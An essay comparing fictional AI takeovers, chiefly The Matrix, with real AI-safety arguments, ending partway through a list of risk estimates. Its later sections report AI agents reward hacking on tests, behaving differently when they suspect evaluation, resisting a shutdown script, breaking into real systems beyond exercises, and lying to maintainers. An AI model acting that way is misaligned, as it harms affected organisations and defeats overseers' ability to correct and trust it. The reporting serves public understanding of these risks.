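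His own example of an AI disaster gives human characters little to do. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system, including the person who asked, into a calculator to get more computing power.

Writers do select for good stories, but it is much harder to show that audiences then mistake those stories for forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, has called this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. Bostrom described the evidence on how people judge risks as ambiguous. Fiction may also help some unlikely-sounding ideas. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that people can use science fiction to test whether fears that seem too far-fetched for a fair hearing become credible.

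Stories about human extinction do exist. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), which accepts Bostrom's criticism of the genre, traces them back to Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's 1805 novel *The Last Man*. Mary Shelley used the same title in 1826 for a novel in which a plague kills almost everybody. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), the last people alive wait in Australia for radioactive fallout to reach them. These exceptions fit Bostrom's argument quite well, because none of the extinctions is sudden. Shute's characters have months in which to fall in love and plant a garden, and the novels about a last man still have a survivor to follow.

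Films in particular tend to show disasters that people can undo. The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024), which analyses the top 200 science fiction films and television shows of each decade, describes a typical plot of the 1950s. A mysterious threat appears in a world like the viewer's own, and the heroes use science to investigate it and work out how to defeat it. Boyd finds much the same in films about AI. The heroes blow up the building, upload a virus or find the off switch, so the plot has to give the machine a building or an off switch. He also points out that a film that ends in total doom is hard to follow with a sequel.

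The villain has to be someone the hero can talk to. *The Matrix* has Agent Smith, who wears a suit, loses his temper and can be beaten in a fight. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), Tom Cruise fights the Entity, an AI with no body. Stat Significant complains that the characters spend much of the first hour explaining the Entity's plan, and that the Entity has none of the charm of a good human villain. A superintelligence is also hard to write because it should be able to outthink the heroes at every step. Sci-fi Interfaces notes that writers get round this by making the machine less clever than it ought to be, like Skynet, or so new that it still has weaknesses, like Colossus.

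The needs of a plot explain why people survive in these stories, which the slave revolt and the hope of dominance could not explain. But the needs of a plot don't explain why the AI enslaves people, since a hero has just as much to do stopping a single murderous doll or a computer that is about to start a nuclear war by mistake, as in *WarGames* (1983).

Critics don't seem to find indifferent machines dull either. Sci-fi Interfaces averaged scores from the review site Rotten Tomatoes and found 76% for stories in which humans don't matter to AI, 68% for stories of subjugation, and 55% for stories of elimination. The groups are small, and critics may like films that draw small audiences. But one of the indifferent AIs is Samantha in *Her* (2013), who outgrows the man who loves her and leaves with the other AIs. That is a good story, although it depends on her having cared about him first.

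### Machines with human ambitions

Perhaps writers choose enslavement because powerful people have so often enslaved others. Nobody has been ruled by a machine, so when people imagine a stronger rival, they draw on what they know of empires, prisons and plantations, and give it a conqueror's desire for territory, labour and obedience. In *Living machines in our cultural imagination*, Szollosy attributes the fear of robots partly to anthropomorphism (treating something as if it were human) and partly to projection (seeing one's own feelings in somebody else). He thinks the underlying anxieties are about two hundred years old and come from the Enlightenment and the factories of the industrial revolution.

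The English writer Samuel Butler gave an early example in his essay "Darwin among the Machines" (1863). He suggested that machines were evolving faster than people and would eventually be to us what we are to horses and dogs. He expected them to treat us kindly, as a sensible farmer treats his animals, because they would need us to look after them. Butler's version has no revolt. He took the relationship he knew best between a cleverer species and a less clever one, and put humans in the animals' position.

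The kind of ruler also seems to change with the times. Sci-fi Interfaces labels the 1960s to the 1980s as the period of "techno-authoritarianism" on screen, when *Alphaville* (1965) and *Colossus* put computers in charge of whole societies. From the 1980s, AI that was simply evil became the fashion. The first period coincides with the Cold War, when many people lived under dictatorships and many others worried about them. The match is suggestive at best, because the survey has no more than one title for each year before 1977, so a couple of films can create an apparent trend.

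Noessel complains in *Untold AI video* that screen AIs are often evil for no reason, or for a human reason such as revenge. This is hard to avoid on screen, because once a film has cast a person as the machine, it is natural to give the machine a person's wishes. About three quarters of the AIs in Noessel's survey are robots, and when an actor can play the robot, a line of dialogue is enough to establish that the character is one. Kidd (2023) studied how genre and the casting of stars shape these characters in film and television.

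Human history is a poor guide to whether machines would enslave people or exterminate them, because human conquerors have done both. H. G. Wells modelled the Martian invasion in *The War of the Worlds* (1898) partly on what European settlers had done to the people of Tasmania, which he described as a war of extermination. A writer who gives machines human ambitions has not necessarily misunderstood machines. The Wachowskis were probably writing about people, and so was Čapek, whose robots began as a joke about factory work.

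None of the four explanations is enough alone. The needs of a plot explain why the machines keep their victims alive, and the other three suggest what the machines might do with them. I put most weight on the plot because it also explains why the slaves so often escape, which would be hard to explain if writers were only expressing a fear of slavery.

### Harms that are hard to film

The same storytelling habits leave some harms out. Suppose hospitals start using an AI system that misses one more cancer per thousand patients than their doctors would. Over ten million patients, that adds up to 10,000 more missed cancers. But doctors miss cancers too, so a patient whose cancer was missed can't tell whether a doctor would have caught it. The harm shows up only when someone compares the system's miss rate with the doctors'. To dramatize it, a screenwriter would probably have to focus on one patient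 and invent an executive who hid the figures, which would turn the film into a story about a cover-up.

Slow harms are also hard to dramatize. If people gradually lose a skill because a machine does the work for them, the loss doesn't happen at any one moment. The hero also has nobody to confront if the cause is a thousand companies each making a reasonable decision. Such harms are easier to portray in a novel, which can cover decades and describe what people are thinking, than in a film, which has about two hours and has to show most of the story from the outside.

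Noessel compared the films and series he studied with 49 recommendations from organisations concerned about AI, and found that 27 had no match on screen. The missing ones included managing the effect of AI on jobs, writing liability law and keeping criminal justice fair. He thinks that careful engineering looks repetitive until it is nearly finished. A story about monitoring AI is also awkward because the writer has to explain the AI and then the monitor before anything can happen.

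### *The Matrix* with indifferent machines

The enslavement in *The Matrix* depends on the machines wanting something from people. Suppose instead that they had no use for humans, no feelings about them, and cared only about building more computers. The war might still happen, since people who darken the sky would be in the way. But after winning it, the machines would turn to fusion, which they have in the film anyway, and would have no reason to take prisoners.

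The plot of *The Matrix* depends on the machines keeping humans prisoner. Without prisoners, there would be no pod for Neo to wake up in and no simulation, so the film would lose the red pill, the kung fu lesson and the bullets that stop in mid-air. Cypher couldn't betray his friends for a steak dinner, because the machines would have no steak to offer and no interest in his friends. Agent Smith would have no role. Even his best scene, in which he has Morpheus tied to a chair and tells him that humanity is a disease, wouldn't make sense, because a machine that didn't care about people would have no reason to insult them.

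Zion, the last human city in the film, might survive for a while. It lies near the Earth's core, where it is still warm, and machines looking for heat might one day drill through it without having planned an attack. The crew of the rebels' ship could carry on with their daily lives, but they would have nobody to free and no reason to think that one gifted man could change anything. A good director could make a film out of that, but it would be closer to *On the Beach*, in which survivors of a nuclear war wait for the fallout to reach them. If the machines were quicker, the story would end before Neo could do anything.

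## Would machines have any reason to farm humans?

The machines in *The Matrix* keep people alive because they need power. Viewers objected to this premise within two weeks of the film's release, and a few numbers and one law of physics are enough to check whether they were right.

### How much power can a person supply?

Most adults eat 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day, which is roughly 100 to 120 watts. *The Human Machine*, a set of UC San Diego physics lecture notes, gives a figure of up to 150 watts for people who eat more. Nearly all of this energy leaves a resting body as heat. In *The grossest idea from The Matrix could lower your energy bill*, the engineer Amin Al-Habaibeh also puts the heat at about 100 watts, the same as an old-fashioned light bulb.

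The human body gets all its energy from food, so the machines can never get more energy out of a captive than they put in. The entertainment site Game Rant adds that they can't grow the food without sunlight. Feeding the dead to the living doesn't help for long. A 68-kilogram person with 15% body fat carries about 390 megajoules in that fat, enough to feed someone else for about six weeks, so each captive would need several hundred corpses to reach old age.

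The machines presumably want electricity, and lukewarm bodies are a bad source of it. An engine can turn heat into work only if the heat flows to somewhere colder, and the smaller the difference in temperature, the less work it can do. The upper limit, known as the Carnot efficiency, is one minus the colder temperature divided by the hotter one, with both in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). A body is at about 310 kelvins and a room at 20°C is at 293:

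1 − 293/310 ≈ 0.055

Even with perfect technology, the machines could turn only about 5.5% of the heat into electricity, or 5.5 to 6.6 watts per captive. On a cold, sunless Earth with surroundings at freezing point, the limit would rise to 12%, but the captives would be harder to keep warm. Real devices fall well short of the limit. In *Human Powered Wearable Computing*, the computer scientist Thad Starner looked for ways to run a computer from its wearer's body and listed body heat among the less practical ones. He paid more attention to leg motion, which wouldn't work for people lying in pods.

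Eight billion people would give off a little under one terawatt (a million million watts) of heat. The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of 19 terawatts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. Everyone's body heat would be about 5% of the energy people already use. Converted to electricity, it would be at most about 50 gigawatts, or a quarter of one per cent of that use.

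The machines could get about six times as much electricity by burning the captives' food in a power station as they could from the captives. That holds even if the station loses roughly two-thirds of the food's energy, as fossil fuels do in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*.

Morpheus's figures don't make the idea more plausible. He says that the body produces "over 25,000 BTUs" of heat, but a BTU, or British thermal unit, is a unit of energy, so the number means little without a length of time. WhatCulture's *The Matrix* calculates that a resting person, who gives off 356 BTUs an hour, would take nearly three days to produce 25,000.

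### What the farm would cost

The 5.5-watt figure also doesn't subtract the energy the machines need to run the pods, the pumps, the harvesters and the robots that hunt the rebels. The lecture notes from UC San Diego compare the brain, which uses about 20 watts, to a laptop. At that rate, it takes three or four captives to run one laptop.

The machines would also have to run the simulation. Members of a futurist mailing list were worrying about this in April 1999, and *Re: Matrix Shmatrix* (Spencer, 1999) quotes one of them on the computing power needed to simulate the whole biosphere down to the atom. The machines could avoid most of that work by simulating only what somebody is looking at, as Bostrom suggests for simulations in general. But they would still have to produce a convincing 1999 for each captive on about a quarter of a laptop.

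Another member, Scott Badger (1999), asked in *Re: Matrix Shmatrix* why the machines didn't use other animals, geothermal heat or nuclear power, and why they didn't keep people in a coma. In *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, David Wheeler (2017), who writes about software security, suggests using cows, which live on vegetation and don't rise up against machines. He also mentions that a sleeping body gives off less heat than a waking one. It also burns less food, though, so the machines would gain nothing by keeping their captives' minds busy.

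The worst problem is Morpheus's line that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion", because machines with a working fusion reactor would not need body heat. With the sun gone, fusion would probably have to power the food supply too, and the farm would then return only about a twentieth of the energy it took in. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to invent an excuse for the pods but admitted that the fusion line defeated it. The best defence he could offer, in *Re: Matrix* (2000), was that Morpheus might have his physics wrong because he went to school in the Matrix.

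People do sometimes put body heat to use. Al-Habaibeh reports that an office building above Stockholm's central station cuts its heating needs by 5 to 10% with warmth from the travellers below. This works because the building needs heat rather than electricity, and because the travellers are there anyway and feed themselves.

### Were the humans originally processors?

Many fans believe that the Wachowskis had a better idea first. In the usual version of the story, the machines were going to use human brains as computer processors, but someone at the studio decided that audiences wouldn't understand, so the machines used humans as batteries instead. Game Rant presents the processor idea as something "the Wachowskis have said", without saying where, and treats the studio's part as a rumour. Wheeler calls the whole story "persistent rumors".

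Ten days after the film opened, fans had already proposed both halves of it as their own ideas. On the same mailing list, Jason Plog imagined the captives as "some kind of handy processor" and called this his "protective rewriting" of the film. A reply, *Re: Matrix Shmatrix* (Jim F., 1999), compared the batteries to Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, in which AIs secretly use the brains of people who travel through a network of teleportation doorways. Jim F. guessed that the screenwriters might have taken the idea from Simmons and simplified it for a film audience.

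Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath" is more promising evidence. It appeared on the film's official website in 1999, according to Barr in *The Matrix*, an online guide to the series. In the story, a man tells the narrator that a missile attack has hit a central processing unit made up of 200,000 people wired in parallel. Years later, the narrator tells his girlfriend that people are all processors or "just cheap memory chips". *Matrix Comics*, from the fan site Matrix Resolutions, suggests that the Wachowskis may originally have meant Morpheus to say something similar.

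Gaiman had read the script before he wrote the story, according to Dynamic Subspace's *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*, so he could have found the processors there. But he could also have noticed the problem with batteries himself, as Plog did. A decade later, the screenwriter John August called the film's explanation senseless and proposed processors as his own fix in *Why do the machines need humans?* (2009).

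The final shooting script does not support the rumour. It matches the finished film almost scene for scene, apart from a subplot about five earlier candidates for "the One", according to Textual Variations' *A Deleted 'Matrix' Subplot Directly Contradicts Its Sequels*. The film's editor, Zach Staenberg, recalled that after one test screening the studio asked only for five to ten minutes of cuts.

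An executive could have interfered earlier, while the Wachowskis were still writing, in which case there might be a draft or a witness. Mahirova's *the original the matrix script included a trans character* reports that Lilly Wachowski herself described the change to Switch's gender, so that change has a witness. None of the evidence here shows that the Wachowskis ever wrote the captives as processors or that the studio made them stop, and the rumour probably lasts because the idea would have made a better film.

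Using humans as processors might not have been a much better plan. Barr prefers this idea, and mentions an estimate that the brain is 100,000 times as energy-efficient as a computer. But each brain needs a body, which raises the power needed from 20 watts to at least 100 and takes many years to grow. Nobody can copy a brain or knows how to run somebody else's program on it. The captives also need their brains for their own lives. In "Goliath", the machines leave them only a tiny fraction of their brain capacity, which seems very little for managing a job and a marriage.

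Another member of the list, Brian Atkins, suggested that no ordinary computer could run the machines' minds, so they had to run on human brains. Yudkowsky replied, "Try explaining THAT to an audience." The idea is also hard to reconcile with *The Animatrix*, where the machines outcompete human industry and go to war before they have plugged any humans in. Real AI models that now match human experts in some fields run on computer chips, which engineers can improve and factories can make by the million. If machines did find a use for neurons, they could try growing the neurons alone, without a person who has to be kept in a simulation.

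### A motive that would work

Wheeler has a cleverer fix, which keeps the batteries but changes the reason for them. It relies on the law that put Sati in danger, which requires the machines to delete any program without a purpose. Wheeler supposes that they adopted this law when they founded their own nation, because programs can copy themselves without limit and would otherwise use up everything. The law became a problem as the machines took over territory during the war, because they now ruled over humans who had no purpose and, strictly speaking, ought to have deleted them.

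Some machines would have been glad to exterminate humanity. Others would have refused, because many humans had surrendered, some had fought on the machines' side, and the first robots had probably come with rules against killing people. Wheeler thinks an attempt at genocide might have started a civil war among the machines, which they avoided by turning humans into batteries. Being a battery takes no skill, so every human was now useful. The machines that feared humans got a secure prison, and those that liked humans got to keep them alive. In this account, the farm makes sense even though the machines had fusion reactors, because power was never its real purpose.

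Wheeler admits that the Wachowskis may not have had this in mind. The films give him some support, since the machines tried to make the first Matrix a happy place and the programs disagree about humans. But the machines have also destroyed Zion five times, so they are willing to kill humans.

It holds together as an account of motive, though, because some of the machines already care whether humans live. Yudkowsky's suggestions in 2000 made the same assumption. He wanted the sequels to drop the batteries and make the Matrix a "deranged interpretation" of some rule about preserving human civilisation, like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. Later that day he called it a "failure of Friendliness", meaning a botched attempt to build an AI that wants what is good for people. Whether a real AI might spare people for such reasons is a separate question from whether it could use them.

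### Is there anything people would be best at?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since made a general case that a superintelligence would have no use for people, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they argue that an AI would keep humanity around only if humanity were the best way to get something it wanted, and that there is a better way to get almost anything. If it wants power, it can build a power plant, and human helpers would only slow construction.

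Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in chess, a human and an AI together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone, and that doctors who use an AI to help with a diagnosis often do worse than the AI does by itself. They also argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need humans for a different point of view, because it could design many kinds of AI mind, which could differ from one another far more than people do and use less energy. They suspect that people who disagree started from an outcome they like and then looked for reasons an AI would want it too.

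Chess and diagnosis are narrow tasks with right answers, and today's models still need human help with work that calls for judgement, as METR found when it asked them to design new tests of AI. But this is a weak objection to an argument about superintelligence. A stronger one is that people could be worth keeping even if they aren't the best possible tool, because they already exist and for a while might be the only tool available.

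AI systems run on chips and electricity, and people currently mine the metals, staff the chip factories and repair the power lines. An AI that got rid of everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. The robots in *R.U.R.* make a similar mistake when they kill the only people who might have known how to make more robots. An AI that could plan ahead would therefore have a reason to keep at least some people alive and working until robots could do the whole job, including building more robots. Nobody knows how long that would take.

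People might stay useful for longer because of a principle economists call comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can design 100 circuits or mend 10 pumps, while a person can design one circuit or mend one pump. The robot is better at both, but it gives up 10 circuits for every pump it mends, while the person gives up only one. If the robot trades the person five circuits for each pump, both gain.

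The arithmetic is correct, but people might still earn too little to live on. If the AI can make as many robots as it likes, it will give a person no more energy for mending a pump than a robot would use to do it. A robot that uses 1,000 watts and takes six minutes over a pump uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, ignoring the energy needed to build it. A person who mends eight pumps a day therefore earns at most 0.8 kilowatt-hours, but needs about 2.4 in food. Similarly, there was still work for horses after the tractor arrived, but it no longer covered the cost of their hay, and farmers bred fewer of them.

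Ricardo's argument also covers only the choice between trading and not trading, but an AI strong enough to rule the world could instead take the land, the mines and the power stations.

Neither argument would justify a farm, because somebody who mends pumps has to be awake and in the physical world. The machines in *The Matrix* have billions of potential workers but keep them all in a simulation, where their work is no use to anyone. Neo, for example, writes software for a company that exists only in the simulation.

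## What do AI-safety researchers fear instead?

Most researchers who worry about advanced AI have in mind machines that have no use for people but could still be dangerous to them. They fear a system that very capably pursues a goal its developers didn't quite intend, and that nobody can stop any longer. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was "an AI accident". The word "accident" fits his argument, which doesn't depend on the machines being hostile.

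### The argument

There are many versions, but most of them go roughly like this:

1. Developers can't write an AI system's goals down in code, so they train the goals in.
2. Training rewards something people can measure, which is never exactly what they want.
3. Capable systems find the difference.
4. Resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal.
5. A capable enough system could therefore prevent people from correcting it.

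The list doesn't include hatred, consciousness or a wish to rule. "Goal" here means only that a system steers towards some result and tries another way when something blocks the first. A chess program has goals in this sense. It takes its opponent's queen without hating its opponent, and it would play the same moves whether or not it felt anything.

Christiano helped to invent the standard way of training AI models on human opinion. People rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and an automatic procedure adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This can go wrong if the ratings don't reflect what is good for people, or if the second model predicts the ratings badly. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosted the Toronto lectures, consider the method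 a "temporary band-aid". Hinton argued that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals people intended.

Automatic checks, the usual alternative to human judgment in programming and mathematics, aren't affected by fatigue or flattery, but they test only what somebody thought to test.

### From a score to a deleted file

In December 2026, the company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. One task is to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of partly assembled software that several teams reuse. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still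 using, then finished without filing a report.

Training could produce an agent like this by scoring it on the number of megabytes it frees. If the files nobody needs add up to 1,500 megabytes, an agent that checks with the other teams and deletes only those files scores 1,500. An agent that also deletes the big file scores 10,600, about seven times as much. Training depends only on the scores, so it strengthens whatever led the agent to delete the big file. After thousands of such tasks, the model may have learned to free space that nobody needs, to raise the score, or to raise the score when nobody is likely to notice. The developers can't easily tell which, because all three lead to the same behaviour on most tasks.

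They could take points away for deleting a file in use, which would probably work in this case. But the score would then depend on a list of files in use, and an agent that deleted files their owners had forgotten to list would outscore a more careful one. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well without doing what people wanted the score to measure.

The damage here is that some programmers lose a day's work. Getting from there to a disaster takes the rest of the argument.

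### Why almost any goal could cause trouble

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for very different goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, sums it up by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A robot that is good at fetching coffee and detects that somebody is about to switch it off has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

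A small calculation shows why the claim is so general. Suppose a system can bring about any one of ten outcomes if it stays on, but only one, being switched off, if it doesn't. Suppose also that its goal is a random ranking of these eleven outcomes. Being off ranks first one time in eleven, or about 9% of the time. If the system can bring about 1,000 outcomes by staying on, that falls to about 0.1%. Money, computers and influence put more outcomes within reach, so the same reasoning favours acquiring them. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version for idealised agents that always choose the best available plan.

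The argument's main weakness is that developers don't choose goals at random. A system that really wanted what its users wanted would prefer to be off whenever they wanted it off. Many tasks also end, and an agent that has to tidy a cache by Friday gains little from accumulating power over decades. The argument's defenders reply that it holds even if the goal is only somewhat wrong, and that companies are building agents for longer, more open-ended work because customers pay for it.

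There is some small-scale evidence. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some OpenAI models interfered with a script that was about to switch them off, apparently to finish a set of maths problems.

Resisting people is also risky for an AI that would probably lose, so one with the wrong goals and limited abilities might do best by cooperating, at least until it became more capable. This explains why AIs with bad goals might not have rebelled yet, but it also makes the argument hard to test, because an AI with good goals and one that is waiting would both behave well today. By the time their behaviour differed, a mistake about an AI's goals would do serious harm.

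### What it would mean to lose control

An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. Christiano, whom Wells quotes, defines it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them would be about as likely to succeed as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano expects that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims off against each other, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). This would not have to involve robots or an open war. If the government then took drastic action, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI itself had caused the problem or a government or tech company had caused it by abusing AI, whereas the rebels in *The Matrix* know that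 there was a war.

Hinton argues that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and compares the task to a five-year-old supervising an adult. The comparison leaves out some advantages that developers have over the child. Developers build the AI, and they can test many copies of it before release, read some of its reasoning and use other AIs to monitor it.

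But they depend on being able to read what the AI is doing, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, thinks this is getting harder. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. The institute's December assessment of the whole field is that "alignment is not solved".

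### How often do AI agents cheat?

The part of the argument with the most evidence is the claim that capable systems find the difference between what is measured and what is intended. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them using a single OpenAI model. The agents had to solve programming problems and could check their code against a set of tests, one of which was wrong.

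Suppose the tests for a program that adds two numbers require 2 + 2 to return 4, 3 + 5 to return 8 and, by mistake, 4 + 4 to return 9. A correct program would fail. A program could pass only by making a special exception for 4 + 4, which the instructions forbid. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway, or stop and report the error.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When Vaid put them in teams with a shared record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who had an empty record and didn't read the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Both groups had read the rule against cheating, but many agents followed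 the score instead once they were told how scoring worked.

Cheating then spread. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked fairly well, especially before the system had accepted anything.

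This looks more like employees padding their expenses than an uprising. When agents explained their cheating, they often noted that the system had accepted the same thing before. They may also have copied cheats simply because a teammate had shown them code that passed, which would explain why so many also copied the rejected cheats.

The experiments don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The habit also weakened easily. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, but the rate fell to 39%, close to the 32% for agents who had never seen a cheat, when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

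Gray Swan's results vary just as much from model to model. The company runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate of any model tested.

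The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and even two Google models differ almost eightfold, at 8.0% and 62.8%. So cheating depends heavily on how a company trains a model, and developers can evidently reduce it. That is good news, and it is evidence against treating the argument as a law of nature. But even at a rate of 0.8%, a million tasks a day would produce 8,000 cases of cheating daily.

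A low rate may also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a "very tentative" experiment that gave Claude models a task with an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

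### AI systems in simulated worlds

Testers commonly watch an AI agent in a mock-up, such as an invented company with invented staff, files and computers. At present, then, people put AIs into simulated worlds, to find out how they behave rather than to pacify them. As in *The Matrix*, the simulation works properly only while its occupant believes it is real.

Neo takes a simulation for the real world, and in 2026 some AI agents made the opposite mistake. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on an invented network. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the real internet. Some of the models took the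 real systems they were acting on for part of the simulation.

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used what it gained to get into a security company's database. When it needed a phone number to open an account, it went looking for money to pay for one. The exercise had nothing to do with money, but money was useful for completing it. This is a very small example of instrumental convergence, the idea that resources such as money are useful for most goals.

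Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic more or less accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic changed its mind after restarting the model from various points in the record and altering the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same evidence without the work that led up to it. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had been reckless about the harm.

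The models look less sinister in the other three incidents, though not entirely safe. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it understood its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of the re-runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task.

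Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious. So these incidents are not attempted takeovers, but they support the claim that an AI can do harm while only trying to finish its task. Anthropic had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its released models, as is normal in such exercises, and expects this behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use.

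Other incidents that summer were harder to excuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests that the British institute ran on Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to Field's account of Christiano's lecture, the agent in one test lied to the maintainers of a piece of software, tried to hide the evidence and invented another user to support its request.

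*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in a simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

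OpenAI also had an incident in July, when a group of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to InternetUA, the agents were looking for the answers to the test they were taking, which makes this a case of reward hacking. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. Anthropic's reassurance about coordination and concealment therefore applies only to its own four incidents.

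None of these systems came close to escaping human control for good. METR's collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the July break-ins, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. The agents all appeared far from able to survive a determined effort to shut them down. The later incidents were more serious. Anthropic discovered its four only afterwards, by searching its records, and one had gone unnoticed from January until August. But the records were still available and included the models' reasoning.

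The hardest thing to know is how models behave when they don't suspect a test. According to Gibbs, Christiano told his audience that AI systems notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the tester wants. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, suspicion of a test influenced the model's behavior in 43% of the records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not report whether this suspicion made the model behave better or worse.

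A model that thinks it is in a simulated test may behave well because it believes someone is watching, which makes it look safer than it is. Or it may behave badly because it believes nobody real can get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated. That seems sensible after the summer of 2026, when models that said this were sometimes wrong.

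### How likely is a takeover?

Christiano is among the more alarmed people in the field. He said in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He puts the risk for the next year at about 10%, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). If the 10% and the coin flip rest on the same assumptions, he must expect the danger to grow quickly, because if no takeover happened in the first year, the risk over the following two would be about 44%.

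In an interview (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. He doubts that any single current method has better than even odds of keeping it under control. He thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, and he hopes that AI systems will work out the solution themselves after that. Christiano recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but gave the interview as a private citizen.

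Numbers like these are judgements, and one way to examine them is to take them apart. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who returned to the technical side of the problem in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), did this in a report of 2021. He asked how likely each step was, given the ones before it, by 2070:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically: 65%
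- people have strong incentives to build it: 80%
- it is much harder to build it without unwanted power-seeking than with it: 40%
- some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%
- the result is that humanity permanently loses power: 40%
- this is an existential catastrophe: 95%

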